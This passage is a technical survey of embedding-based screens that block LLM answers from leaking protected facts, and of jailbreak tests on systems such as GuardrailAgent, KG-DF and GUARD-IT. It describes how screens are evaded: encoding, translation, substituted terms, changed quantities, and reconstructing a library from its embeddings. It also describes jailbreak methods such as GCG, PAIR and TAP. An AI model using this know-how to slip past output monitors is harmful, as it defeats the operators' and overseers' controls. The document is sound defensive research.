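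A missed triple does less harm when a secret has several parts, because one match is enough to block an answer. Claude missed 13.2% of facts when it wrote triples directly. At that rate, an extractor would miss all three parts of a three-part secret only about 0.2% of the time, if the misses were independent and the library listed each part. The misses won't be fully independent, since one convoluted sentence can hide all three parts, but a single secret ingredient is still harder to catch.

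Some knowledge fits badly into triples, however good the extractor is. Suppose the pottery's chatbot writes, "Fire Merrow Blue at 1,240 degrees if shell makes up more than a tenth of the mix, and otherwise at 1,100." An extractor can produce one triple for each temperature and one for the share of shell, but a triple has no place for the "if" that connects them. The extractor could put the condition into the object, as in "1,240 degrees if shell exceeds a tenth", but the embedding of that long object would blend two facts. Triples also lose the order of steps in a procedure. "Grind, sieve, then soak" and "soak, sieve, then grind" yield the same three triples, so a screen could confuse a secret process with a textbook one that uses the same steps in a different order.

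*RefChecker* (2024), an early system that looks for invented claims in a model's answer by splitting it into triples and checking each against a reference text, ran into similar limits. Its developers acknowledged that triples favour local context and that the system handled mainly plain text, not yet tables, code or mathematics. Earlier checkers had judged whole sentences or parts of sentences. According to *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025), which used the tool, RefChecker agreed with human annotators better than three of its predecessors, by 6.8 to 26.1 points. This is some evidence for using triples as the unit of checking, although the systems also differed in other ways. The result doesn't show that distance works as a method of checking them. In the 2025 study, a 70-billion-parameter language model both extracted and verified the triples, and a distance rule was meant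 to replace that computationally heavy verification.

### Facts missing from the library

Even with a perfect extractor, a screen can't catch a fact that is missing from its library, and the people who compile the library usually can't see what the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap in unlearning, where the forget set serves the same purpose as the library.

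The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, so that they could control exactly what a model knew. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 authors, then had it unlearn five of the ten. The average probability it gave to correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 on the unlearned facts, but only to 0.624 on the other five facts about the same authors. It also fell to 0.658 on authors not targeted for unlearning, so nearly all of the drop on the other five facts was general damage to the model.

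A screen would have the same gap for a simpler reason. An entry matches only text close to it, so an entry for an author's birthplace doesn't help catch text about her father's profession. Kim and colleagues found that asking a model to forget facts it had never learned damaged its other abilities, whereas a surplus library entry leaves the model unchanged and only adds some false alarms. An operator can therefore err on the side of listing too much.

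Listing enough of the prohibited knowledge is harder. Kim and colleagues compared several ways of reconstructing 400 taught question-and-answer pairs without access to the training data. A language model that recalled what it could about the authors produced 392 pairs, which covered 17.7% of the taught ones. A probing method from an earlier benchmark produced 4,000 pairs and covered 15.8%. Their own method asks the model for everything it remembers about a person, turns the answers into triples, asks follow-up questions about the details, and keeps only what the model repeats consistently. It produced only 300 pairs but covered 37.8%, more than twice as much as the 4,000-pair list.

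These figures are conservative because a taught answer often bundles several facts, such as a full name and a birthplace, and it counted as covered only if a single reconstructed pair contained all of them. The list held at least one of the component facts for more than half of the missed answers, so it covered at least 69% of the taught answers fully or partly. One author born in Dhaka was listed as "located" there, which the strict judge rejected but a distance rule might well accept. The model was also small and old (LLaMA-2-7B), and the facts were simple biographical ones. Kim and colleagues write that long narratives and procedural knowledge may need a different treatment.

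How much this matters depends on who owns the secret. The pottery can write down its own recipe, but nobody has a complete list of what a model has learned about making weapons, and the useful parts may be details that an expert compiling the list would take for granted.

An operator who removes near-duplicates from a reference library by similarity alone can also lose distinct entries. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, designed a filter for a stream of unlearning requests, many of which repeat earlier ones. They found that embedding similarity alone is unsafe for spotting repeats, because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" are almost the same sentence but contain different private facts. Their filter therefore has a second test, which removes the doubtful piece from the request, measures how much the model's prediction error changes, and keeps the piece if the change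 is large.

### Matching a passage to its source

Older research is fairly encouraging about using embeddings to match reworded text. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from copying strings of its training data exactly. The model still produced near-copies, especially when a prompt asked for a change of style, so exact matching was evidently too strict. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023), Krishna and colleagues tried matching by meaning. They imagined a provider that stores everything its model writes and searches this store for the nearest match to a suspicious passage. Automatic paraphrasing got past the detectors they tested, but the search still traced most of the paraphrased passages to their originals.

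A store of past outputs is similar to a reference library, but paraphrased text is easier to match in it. A passage contains many names and details, some of which survive any paraphrase, while a triple has only its subject, relation and object.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) supports Krishna and colleagues' finding with a test on DiSC, a collection of the same texts rewritten in different styles. Under an embedding model with only 80 million parameters, two versions of a text had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, and 98.8% of a text's nearest neighbours came from the same source. Even small embedding models are therefore good at recognising a reworded passage among unrelated ones. Screening for glaze secrets would be easy if the harmless traffic were all on unrelated topics, such as weather and cake recipes.

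### Neighbours that share the wording

The hard cases are texts that resemble a library entry and say something else. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, ran an early test with prompts rather than answers. They took 250 pairs of a safe and an unsafe prompt with similar wording and measured their similarity under 11 embedding models. To make the models comparable, they rescaled the scores so that 0 is the average for two random prompts and 1 means identical:

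$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - \cos_{\text{mean}}}{1 - \cos_{\text{mean}}}.$$

The result depended on how the two prompts differed. Pairs that used the same word in a literal and a figurative sense averaged 0.36, so the models told them apart fairly well. Pairs in which only the context differed averaged 0.59. One such pair asked about the best way to steal a car, with and without the words "in GTA 4" (a video game). The models did worst on historical questions, which averaged 0.64.

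In a second test, GPT-4 changed a few words in each of 939 unsafe prompts to make five safe versions, and Kim and colleagues recorded how similar each prompt was to its closest safe version. The average similarity ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the embedding model, and lower was better. Larger models of the same family scored lower, but training on contradictory sentences did not help. SimCSE scored 0.73 with it and 0.68 without it.

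Adeola's main experiment compares an original passage with a faithful rewrite by a language model and a harmless near-copy that has one fact changed, across 8,327 test cases. In one case, the original describes charged particles near a magnesium surface, and the near-copy changes magnesium to beryllium. Other near-copies change a number, the order of events or the direction of cause and effect. In 99.58% of cases, the embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original than it placed the faithful rewrite.

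That figure somewhat overstates the problem. The rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, so length also affected the model's result, and the gap was wider for the longest rewrites. But even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, the altered copy was closer by an average of 0.12.

Single sentences show similar results. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding two harmless words to a sentence about research grants changed its embedding more than negating it did. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that reversing the meaning of a medical instruction hardly changed its embedding. Scores in the table are comparable only within one embedding model.

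| Pair of texts | Embedding model | Cosine similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and longer faithful rewrite (average) | F2LLM-v2-80M | 0.827 | Adeola |
| Passage and copy with one fact changed (average) | F2LLM-v2-80M | 0.992 | Adeola |
| "may be available" and "may very well be available", in a long sentence | SONAR | 0.96 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* |
| The same pair with one sentence negated | SONAR | 0.98 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* |
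| "Withhold the study drug…" and "Administer the study drug…" | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.961 | Frias |

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces this to how embedding models learn what a word means from the words around it. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" occur in much the same surroundings, as do opposites such as "hot" and "cold". *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negations with harmless insertions and found that only some embedding models could tell them apart.

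Frias's study is the most useful for a screen because it examines a similarity check in an actual product. The check, a "drift guard", compares a rewritten instruction for an AI agent with the original and raises an alarm if the similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning. All of them scored at least 0.83, so it raised no alarms. A screen would instead block texts whose similarity to the reference is high. With the same cut-off, it would have blocked all 56 altered texts and also the 15 faithful rewordings that Frias used as controls, which scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

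Changed quantities and weakened obligations ("must" turned into "should") were the hardest edits to detect, ahead of negation. This matters for recipes, where the secret is often an amount. If the pottery's library says that Merrow Blue contains 12% shell, the screen is likely to flag a chatbot's mention of a well-known glaze with 4% shell.

Swapping two roles should be about as hard to detect, since "the pottery supplies the museum" and "the museum supplies the pottery" contain the same words. Adeola pooled the swaps with the other alterations, so there is no separate score for them. Frias cites PAWS, a 2019 collection of sentence pairs that share wording but differ in meaning. Models got these pairs wrong until they were trained on such pairs.

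It would be a mistake to conclude that embeddings ignore meaning. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and restate it by replacing nearly all of them. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6%. Any measure that responds to wording will get such pairs backwards. Frias therefore also wrote pairs in which reversals and restatements overlapped equally with the original, and scored nine configurations of embedding models by AUROC. This is the chance that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings, so 0.5 is guesswork. On the natural kind of pairs, 13 of 18 tests gave exactly 0, because every reversal scored above every restatement. On the balanced pairs, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the two best models reached 0.79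 to 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap. The embeddings do contain information about meaning, but differences in wording swamp it. (The samples are small, with ten pairs of each type per task, all from one project.)

Training can make a model better at recognising faithful rewrites but worse at telling other texts apart. Adeola trained the 80-million-parameter model on 66,610 examples to rank the faithful rewrite first, which raised its success rate on the test cases from 0.4% to 29.4%. But on a standard set of sentence pairs, the gap in average similarity between pairs in which one sentence implies the other and pairs that contradict each other shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. In the DiSC search, the share of neighbours from the right source fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. The trained model also penalised omissions, which is a problem for a screen because a leak may reveal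 only part of an entry.

All of these tests used embeddings of prompts, sentences or passages. A triple is much shorter, so changing one word should move its embedding further. The operator could also compare triples part by part, subject with subject and object with object, and require all three parts to match. This might separate 12% from 4%, or mussel shell from oyster shell, better than one similarity score for the whole text. The advantage is plausible and would take little effort to test.

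### Why one threshold must trade one error for the other

In the glaze example, the denial was closer to the library entry than the paraphrase was, so any threshold that caught the paraphrase also blocked the denial. Nearly all of Adeola's cases follow the same pattern, with the altered copy in place of the denial.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, make the same argument about semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. Two questions can be nearly identical and need different answers, for example because one adds a condition. They ran three collections of real prompts through a cache with a similarity cut-off of 0.90. The stored answer was valid for only 15.8% of the matches among chat prompts, 14.2% among search queries and 53.3% in a classification task. Some of the invalid matches may be due to a loose cut-off,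 since they used an E5 model, and E5 models tend to give high similarity scores.

Their theoretical point is that a cleverer way of comparing embeddings can only go so far. Let $X$ stand for the texts, $Z$ for their embeddings and $Y$ for whether a match is valid. Since $Z$ is computed from $X$ alone, it cannot contain more information about $Y$ than $X$ does:

$$I(Y; Z) \le I(Y; X).$$

A classifier that uses only embeddings cannot recover information the embedding model discarded. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters on cache entries that an attacker had planted. Each entry combined a common question with extra words that led to a wrong answer. With 5% false positives allowed, a classifier that used only the embeddings of the two questions caught 61.5% of the planted entries, while one that used signals from the text itself caught 96.7%.

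Deletion Gain, the main signal in Zhang and colleagues' cache, might be useful in a screen. The cache deletes stretches of the stored question and checks whether what remains is closer to the user's question. If it is, the deleted stretch was probably an addition. A screen could use the same method to find a prohibited fact buried in a long sentence about something else, deleting the padding until the rest lies close to a library entry. The cache does this in a fraction of a millisecond because it embeds all the shortened versions when it first stores a question. A screen would have to embed them on the spot because each answer is new. Every extra version also adds a chance of a false match.

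Frias found that the best similarity cut-off shifted by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26, between pairs that shared most of their words and pairs that shared few. If the best cut-off for near-copies were 0.90, the best one for thorough rewordings might be about 0.64. A screen set to 0.90 would then miss many rewordings, while one set to 0.64 would block almost any sentence that shares its phrasing with an entry.

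To correct for this, Frias made the cut-off depend on how many words the two texts share. The adjusted check's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of error, was 75% on the texts used to tune it but 53% on texts from a separate writing session. A model trained to detect contradictions did no better on the new texts. An operator who tested the adjusted check only on in-house examples would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

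Storing several rewordings of each fact is a more promising remedy. The screen then covers many small regions around the fact instead of one large one, so the operator can use a stricter threshold and still cover the anticipated rewordings. Another option is to use embedding distance only to select answers for closer reading, a task embeddings do well. The operator would set a loose threshold and have a language model compare each flagged answer with the matching entry. The language-model judge in Zhang and colleagues' comparison took 4.4 seconds per match and caught between 69.5% and 100% of the planted entries, depending on the attack. If the distance rule flagged 2% of answers, this judge would add about 0.09 seconds to the average answer, though users whose answers were flagged would notice the wait.

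### Encodings, translation and substituted terms

Disguise poses a different problem from paraphrase because it may remove all the words the comparison depends on. An embedding model first splits a text into short pieces that it was trained on. An encoded sentence breaks into fragments with no meaning of their own, and its embedding is likely to capture little beyond the fact that it looks like code. Large embedding models may recognise the most common encodings, but an operator shouldn't count on that.

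Decoding reverses this completely if the encoding is reversible and the operator identifies it, because the decoded sentence has the same characters as the original and therefore the same distance from the library. Simple clean-up removes some lighter disguises in the same way. Adeola, for instance, standardised the characters, removed invisible ones and collapsed repeated spaces before embedding, because stray line breaks in the scientific texts might otherwise have given the model a shortcut. The same clean-up also removed non-ASCII characters, which is fine for an English benchmark but could delete a Russian or Chinese answer in a screen before the comparison.

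A screen may not need to decode translated text if its embedding model is multilingual. SONAR, the model behind the negation example, was designed to place sentences from about 200 languages in one space. With an English-only model, the screen must first translate the answer back into English. This produces a paraphrase of the original, so recall will at best match the screen's usual recall on paraphrases. Translation can also change unusual names. A merrow is a mermaid in Irish folklore, so a translator that takes the word literally could return a recipe for "mermaid blue", which no longer has the right subject.

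A substituted term has less effect when more of the sentence stays the same. The insensitivity that causes false alarms helps here. If changing magnesium to beryllium leaves a passage at a similarity of 0.99, changing it to a code word might not lower the similarity much further, and the screen would still block the passage. The screen is less reliable for short texts, and it has nothing to match if the speaker replaces every important noun. Synonyms alone badly hurt search performance on the simple sentences of the LIMIT test, and a triple is even shorter than those sentences.

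To undo a substitution, the software needs the conversation in which the user and the model agreed on it. A language model used as the extractor could read this conversation and write its triples in plain English with the original terms, much as SocraticKG's extractor replaces pronouns with names. The extractor would then handle decoding, translation and the reversal of substitutions. But an extractor smaller than the chatbot may not be able to interpret everything the chatbot can write.

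### The library as a target

Storing only the embeddings would not reliably protect the library from a thief, because software can often reconstruct a text from its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a program that guesses the text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess, repeatedly. It recovered most texts of about a sentence word for word. The method needs access to the embedding model, which anyone can get if the operator uses a public one. Triples are shorter than the texts in that experiment, so an operator should assume that a thief could reconstruct much of a stolen library.

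An embedding has to preserve a fact's content for the screen to recognise a paraphrase, but a thief can recover that same content from the embedding. The operator could add a secret prefix to every text before embedding it. In the cache study, Zhang and colleagues found that such a prefix stopped all planted entries that relied on text optimised against the embedding model, but only 37.5% and 61.4% of those in the two groups written in fluent language. They did not test whether the prefix protects stored embeddings from reconstruction, and it would certainly fail if the thief stole it too.

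Compiling the library is itself a risk, because the best way to find out what a model knows is to extract it from the model's answers. In the unlearning study, Kim and colleagues needed about four minutes per person to extract and organise what the model remembered, and they acknowledge that the method could expose sensitive information. They also used GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model, to turn the answers into triples and questions. An operator who did the same would be sending its secrets to another company. The lists were nearly as good when they replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, open models that an operator can run on its own machines.

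## Jailbreak experiments with reference-based screens

The error rates reported so far come from tests in which nobody was attacking the extractors and embedding models. A few research groups have tested whole systems with a stored library against jailbreak attacks. None of these systems implements the complete design, and most compare the library with the user's prompt rather than the model's answer. Low attack success rates are common in this work, but checking the answer contributed much to only a few of them.

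### Comparing answers with earlier jailbroken answers

GuardrailAgent, by Chang and colleagues, comes closest to a reference-based output screen. It first checks the prompt against about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreak techniques. If the prompt passes, the model answers. The system then compares the answer with about 900 answers that jailbroken models gave in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and blocks it if the similarity is high enough. The language model GPT-4.1-mini runs both checks, using similarity search as a tool.

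The output check relies on jailbroken answers resembling one another. For instance, they often accept a role the attacker assigned or give step-by-step instructions for something forbidden. The library therefore holds examples of how a compromised model writes, and a match is weak evidence of which facts an answer contains. The pottery's chatbot could mention mussel shell in one polite sentence about the history of glazes without resembling any of the 900 entries. If the check recognises an answer as a refusal, it also returns that answer without searching the library, so an answer that refuses at the start and then gives the information might never be compared with the entries.

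Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent on ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they chose because these models have weak safety training. They applied nine attack methods to 160 harmful requests, for a total of 1,440 prompts for each of the first two models. They used only seven of the methods on GPT-3.5-turbo, for a total of 1,120 prompts. GuardrailAgent flagged between 93.1% and 94.0% of these attacks, depending on the model. Llama Guard 4, which also checks both prompts and answers, flagged between 69.1% and 73.1%. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts that people had written in real conversations, GuardrailAgent flagged 87.5% and Llama Guard 4 flagged 54.0%.

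Nearly all of GuardrailAgent's success came from the prompt check. The output check added 0.8 percentage points on ChatGLM3-6B, 2.2 on Vicuna-7B and 2.0 on GPT-3.5-turbo. These figures understate its value, because some prompts that get past the first check produce a harmless answer, leaving the output check nothing to catch. Chang and colleagues therefore separately analysed the attacks that had drawn unsafe content from ChatGLM3-6B, according to the automated grader StrongREJECT. The prompt check caught 86.3% of these attacks, and the output check caught 15.9% of the rest, which raised overall detection to 88.5%. Other percentages in the paper suggest that about 70 harmful answers reached the output check, which stopped about 11.

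This is the closest thing to a published recall figure for a reference-based output screen under attack, and it is low. The test was hard, though, because the prompt check had already removed the easier cases. Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse, catching 13.7% at the output stage of the attacks that its own prompt check had missed, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 3.1%. AutoDefense, in which several language models examine each answer together, caught 47.3% of all the confirmed jailbreaks, but it checks only answers, so its test included the easier cases. A fair comparison would run GuardrailAgent's output check alone on the same full set, which Chang and colleagues' comparison does not include.

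An output check with low recall can still be useful if the system learns from the attacks it catches. When GuardrailAgent's output check catches an attack that the prompt check missed, the system adds the prompt to its prompt library. Chang and colleagues started the system with an empty library and no outside material, and its detection rate at the prompt stage rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 adversarial prompts. Most of the gain came from attacks built on a fixed template, where one caught example is enough to recognise the rest. The system learned much more slowly against PAIR and TAP, in which an attacking language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.

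The whole system wrongly flagged 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts. One was an imagined travel guide's request for a one-day itinerary for Rome. It matched a stored "jailbreak" that was also a request for an itinerary, with advice on travel gear. GuardrailAgent builds its library automatically from popular datasets, and the library evidently contained prompts that were not attacks. Operators who collect prohibited material automatically can expect such entries, and each one blocks innocent users until someone removes it.

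The 1.6% rate is weak evidence of how the screen treats legitimate questions close to a prohibited subject, because the harmless prompts were ordinary requests, such as an email asking for a homework extension, plus some in which the user assigns the model a role. Chang and colleagues also do not report a separate false-positive rate for the output check. That check took 3.6 seconds on average, mostly spent waiting for the external language model, on top of 6.8 seconds for the prompt check. Most users of a live chat would find that too slow.

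### Forbidden phrases during generation

GUARD, the unlearning system by Deng and colleagues, compares text with a library of stored answers while the model is generating it. A small classifier first decides whether the prompt asks about something in the forget set. If so, the system retrieves the most similar stored answer, and a language model picks out the phrases that reveal the protected information. GUARD then forbids those phrases, but only for that reply.

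The model then writes by beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and extends each by one word piece at a time. Every extension has a cost, and only the cheapest candidates survive:

$$\text{cost} = -\log P(\text{next piece} \mid \text{text so far}) + \text{penalty}_{\text{exact}} + \text{penalty}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

The logarithm term is smaller for likelier continuations. An infinite penalty removes a candidate. The exact penalty becomes infinite as soon as the text begins to reproduce a forbidden phrase. The meaning penalty grows with the similarity between the last word and the forbidden phrases, and becomes infinite when that similarity reaches the system's cut-off of 0.5.

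This method steers the model to a different answer rather than blocking a finished one. If "mussel shell" is forbidden, the pottery's chatbot might say that Merrow Blue gets its colour from crushed cobalt. A rival would see no gap or refusal confirming that the chatbot has a secret, but an honest customer would believe something false about the glaze.

Deng and colleagues tested GUARD on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, with Llama2-7B. They measured the overlap between the model's answers and the ones it was meant to forget with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The overlap was 0.985 before filtering. Exact matching alone lowered it to 0.497, matching by meaning alone to 0.424, and the two together to 0.391, close to the 0.408 scored by a model that had not been trained on the forgotten authors. Answers about other authors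 did not get worse, because the classifier let those questions through to the unmodified model.

These results are evidence that comparing both meaning and strings works better than comparing strings alone. They don't show that GUARD stops paraphrased leaks, because ROUGE-L counts shared words. If the model conveyed an author's birthplace in entirely different words, the score would fall and the leak would look like successful forgetting. GUARD could also miss a paraphrase in which no single word resembles a forbidden phrase.

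The main experiments include no jailbreak attack, but one would probably target the prompt classifier, because the forbidden phrases depend on it. If an attacker disguises a question well enough to pass the classifier, the system retrieves no forbidden phrases and doesn't restrict the model's answer. The screen therefore loses the main advantage of screening outputs, which is independence from the prompt. Comparing every answer with the whole library would avoid this dependence, but it would require many more comparisons for each word and cause more false alarms.

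### Triples that warn the model

The parts of KG-DF, by Liu and colleagues, look most like those of the complete design, but KG-DF does not compare the model's answer with anything. It stores triples, embeds them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and finds the nearest one by cosine similarity. It also has the most impressive results, with attack success at or near zero on five models.

To build the library, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write sentences about 16 areas of harm, such as fraud and malware, and about 15 areas of general knowledge. The same model turned the sentences into triples and, at run time, extracts keywords from the user's prompt. The system retrieves the triple nearest to the keywords and adds it to the prompt as a warning. The protected model must put the warning into a sentence, judge whether the request conflicts with it, and then answer or refuse.

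One of the triples is (hack corporate network instructions, illegal, crime). It labels a kind of request as illegal but contains no hacking instructions. The library is therefore nearly harmless if stolen, which is an advantage over a list of secrets. However, it could not screen answers for prohibited facts, because it contains none of them.

Liu and colleagues tested KG-DF against three attacks, PAIR, TAP and GCG, the last of which appends a seemingly meaningless string found by automated search. On Vicuna-7B, KG-DF cut the success rate of GCG from 88% to 0%, of TAP from 34% to 0% and of PAIR from 88% to 6%. On GPT-4, it cut the success rate of TAP from 20% to 0% and of PAIR from 34% to 0%. They did not run GCG on the closed models. The false-positive rate was between 3% and 8% on XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous. XSTest is more demanding than the ordinary requests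 used to test GuardrailAgent, and closer to the ceramics teacher's situation.

It is unclear how much of the reduction in successful attacks comes from the triples. Self-Reminder, a defence that has no library and only tells the model to follow its safety guidelines, lowered TAP's success rate on GPT-4 from 20% to 2% and PAIR's from 34% to 4%. It was much less effective against GCG on a DeepSeek model, where it lowered the success rate only from 36% to 28%, while KG-DF lowered it to 2%. Self-Reminder also refused more harmless questions than KG-DF on all five models, so the retrieved knowledge may help the model tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

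Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of presenting the triple. Attack success was 13% when they attached it to the prompt unchanged, 11% when they first rewrote it as a sentence, and zero when they asked the model to judge the request before answering. The instruction to judge first matters a lot, but none of the three versions used it without a triple, so the results don't separate the two effects.

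The quality of the match seems to matter less. When a decades-old word-frequency method chose the keywords, GPT-4 rated them only 37% relevant to the original prompt, yet attacks succeeded just 9% of the time. Keywords from GPT-3.5-turbo were rated 88% relevant and reduced attack success to zero. KG-DF can work with such poor matches, unlike a distance rule that blocks text automatically, because a language model makes the final decision and may recognise a harmful request even when the warning is about something else.

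### Libraries of prompts

*Mitigating adversarial manipulation in LLMs* (Pingua, 2024) reports an attack success rate of 2.08% for Prompt-G, which appears to strongly support embedding-based screening. Prompt-G applies this screening to prompts, using databases of 666 known jailbreak prompts and 390 harmful questions. It compares the user's question with the stored questions and the accompanying instructions with the stored jailbreaks. If both match, it replaces the instructions with its own and removes the randomness from the model's output. A separate classifier then checks the answer for toxic language. It doesn't compare the answer with stored references, and it would presumably pass a polite phishing email.

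The 2.08% attack success rate is the filter's overall error rate. Pingua gave the filter 190 harmful questions, of which it missed two, and 50 harmless ones, of which it wrongly flagged three, for a total of five errors in 240 questions. The figure therefore counts three blocked harmless questions as successful attacks, and it assumes that Llama 2 13B, the protected model, answered safely whenever the filter recognised a harmful question. The filter missed 1.05% of the harmful questions and flagged 6% of the harmless ones.

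Even the 1.05% figure probably makes the filter look more effective than it is. Pingua cites the same source for the test questions and the stored ones, so many of the 190 test questions may be identical or nearly identical to library entries. Testing with stored questions shows that the filter can find entries in its database, but gives little evidence of how well it catches rewordings.

One peer reviewer noticed part of the problem. In PeerJ's *Review History* (2024), the reviewer finds it unclear how the attack success rate was calculated and asks whether anyone had checked that an output labelled as an SQL injection, an attack on a database, was a real one. The reviewer also asks for the threshold behind the toxicity classifier's yes-or-no decision. The published article explains that the label is "toxic" when the toxic score is the higher of the two. But for the embedding search, which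 does most of the filtering, the article specifies only "high similarity" and gives no number. The journal's editor accepted the revised article without a second round of outside review.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, another unlearning system, unrelated to GUARD. It also starts by matching the prompt, but it then changes the model's internal computation. It groups the forget set into clusters of similar texts and stores each cluster's centre. A gate compares the prompt's embedding with these centres and opens at a cosine similarity of 0.55. The system then rotates the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, away from the direction associated with that cluster. If the gate stays shut, the model runs unchanged.

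The gate opened for 86% of questions about forgotten authors. When Turani and colleagues wrapped the same questions in seven kinds of jailbreak template, it opened for 74%. It also opened for 1% of unrelated inputs. The templates raised the miss rate from 14% to 26%, perhaps because the extra text moved the embedding of the whole prompt away from the question's subject. An output screen would avoid this weakness to the extent that the answer doesn't repeat the template.

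GUARD-IT's response to a match also affected how much leaked. Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. The model's answers still overlapped heavily with the forgotten ones, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.80 and 0.72 on two test sets, compared with 0.50 and 0.56 under the rotation. The model apparently often answered despite the instruction. An output screen can withhold the text whether or not the model follows such an instruction.

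Suppressing knowledge can also reveal that the system is protecting it. Turani and colleagues ran membership-inference attacks, which use how well a model predicts a text to guess whether it was in the training data. Before unlearning, the attacks distinguished the texts to be forgotten from unseen ones almost perfectly. Under GUARD-IT, four of the five attacks did worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.25, because the rotation had made the model worse at predicting the forgotten texts than texts it had never seen. An attacker who knows this can reverse the decision rule and reach an AUROC of about 0.75.

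*Reflex-Guard* classifies prompts with a model trained on their embeddings. Although it is not a reference-based screen, its tests show that decoding and the choice of threshold strongly affect detection. It caught all 100 harmful prompts encoded in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, when it decoded them first, but only 7% when it didn't. This is good evidence for decoding text before embedding it.

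The threshold result is less trustworthy. At the default threshold of 0.25, the classifier caught none of 60 prompts made by DrAttack, which takes a harmful request apart and reassembles it inside a harmless template. At 0.03, it reportedly caught all 60 with no false alarms, because none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. But its reported precision and recall at 0.25 imply that about 124 of those harmless prompts scored above 0.25, so the two results can't both be right. Even if the lower threshold did work as described, the researchers chose it by looking at the same attacks they then counted as caught.

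The table compares these systems. For some, the published measure is a detection or miss rate rather than an attack success rate.

| System | What it compares | Where in the pipeline | Models | Attacks | Attack success before and after | False positives | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent (Chang and colleagues) | Prompts and answers with stored jailbreak prompts and answers | Before and after generation | ChatGLM3-6B (confirmed jailbreaks only) | Nine methods, including GCG, PAIR and TAP | 100% before; 13.7% pass the prompt check and 11.5% pass both checks | 1.6%, whole system | Against the prompt check only |
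| GUARD (Deng and colleagues) | Next words with forbidden phrases | During generation | Llama2-7B and others | None in the main experiments | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| KG-DF (Liu and colleagues) | Prompt keywords with triples | Before generation, as a warning | Five, including Vicuna-7B and GPT-4 | GCG, PAIR, TAP | 4–88% before; 0–6% after | 3–8% | None aimed at the library |
| Prompt-G (Pingua) | Prompts with stored jailbreaks and questions | Before generation | Llama 2 13B | 190 harmful questions | Not measured; filter misses 1.05% | 6% | No |
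| GUARD-IT (Turani and colleagues) | Prompts with cluster centres | Before and during generation | Llama, Gemma and Qwen models | Seven jailbreak templates | Not measured; gate misses 14% of plain and 26% of wrapped questions | 1% | For membership inference only |
| *Reflex-Guard* | Nothing stored; trained classifier on prompts | Before generation | None; prompts only | GCG-style, Base64, DrAttack | Not measured; misses 0%, 0% and 100% at the default threshold | About 6%, implied | No |

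### What counts as a successful attack

The figures in the table do not form a ranking, because the researchers counted different things. In GuardrailAgent's results on ChatGLM3-6B, for example, 6.1% of all attack prompts escaped detection, but 11.5% of the prompts that drew unsafe content did. For OpenAI's moderation service, counting only the prompts that drew unsafe content lowers the undetected share from 60.4% to 54.5%. Attacks that don't work are often crude, and filters differ in which of them they catch easily.

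The number of confirmed jailbreaks depends on the thresholds used in grading. StrongREJECT gives each answer a jailbreak score and a refusal score, both between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak if its jailbreak score was at least 0.6 and its refusal score was below 0.6. An answer that scored 0.55 on both would therefore count as safe. When a screen guards particular facts, such an answer could be evasive but still contain the one ingredient the pottery wanted to hide.

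Liu and colleagues, by contrast, count an attack as successful if the model produces unsafe or incorrect content, as judged by a language model and human participants. Under this definition, a confident but false recipe for Merrow Blue could count as a successful attack, even though the pottery's real recipe would remain secret.

Another method in Pingua's article uses a small reference library to judge how well 75 jailbreak prompts worked on four kinds of request. For each request, Pingua took the model's answer under a well-known jailbreak called DAN as the reference, measured how similar the other answers were to it, and split them into two clusters. Pingua counted the more similar cluster as successful, which gave success rates between 74% and 82%. But splitting answers into two clusters always produces a more similar one, so this method would have counted some answers as successful even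 if the model had refused every request.

Unlearning researchers also ask whether the model behaves as if it had never learned the material. In Deng and colleagues' comparison on Llama2-7B, a plain output filter leaked nothing that ROUGE-L could detect, scoring 0.0 on the forgotten questions against 0.391 for GUARD. Yet it did far worse than GUARD on a statistical test of resemblance to an ignorant model, because a model that had never heard of the authors in the questions would not go silent when asked about them. An operator who wants to keep a recipe secret would prefer the filter, unless they must also hide that the secret exists.

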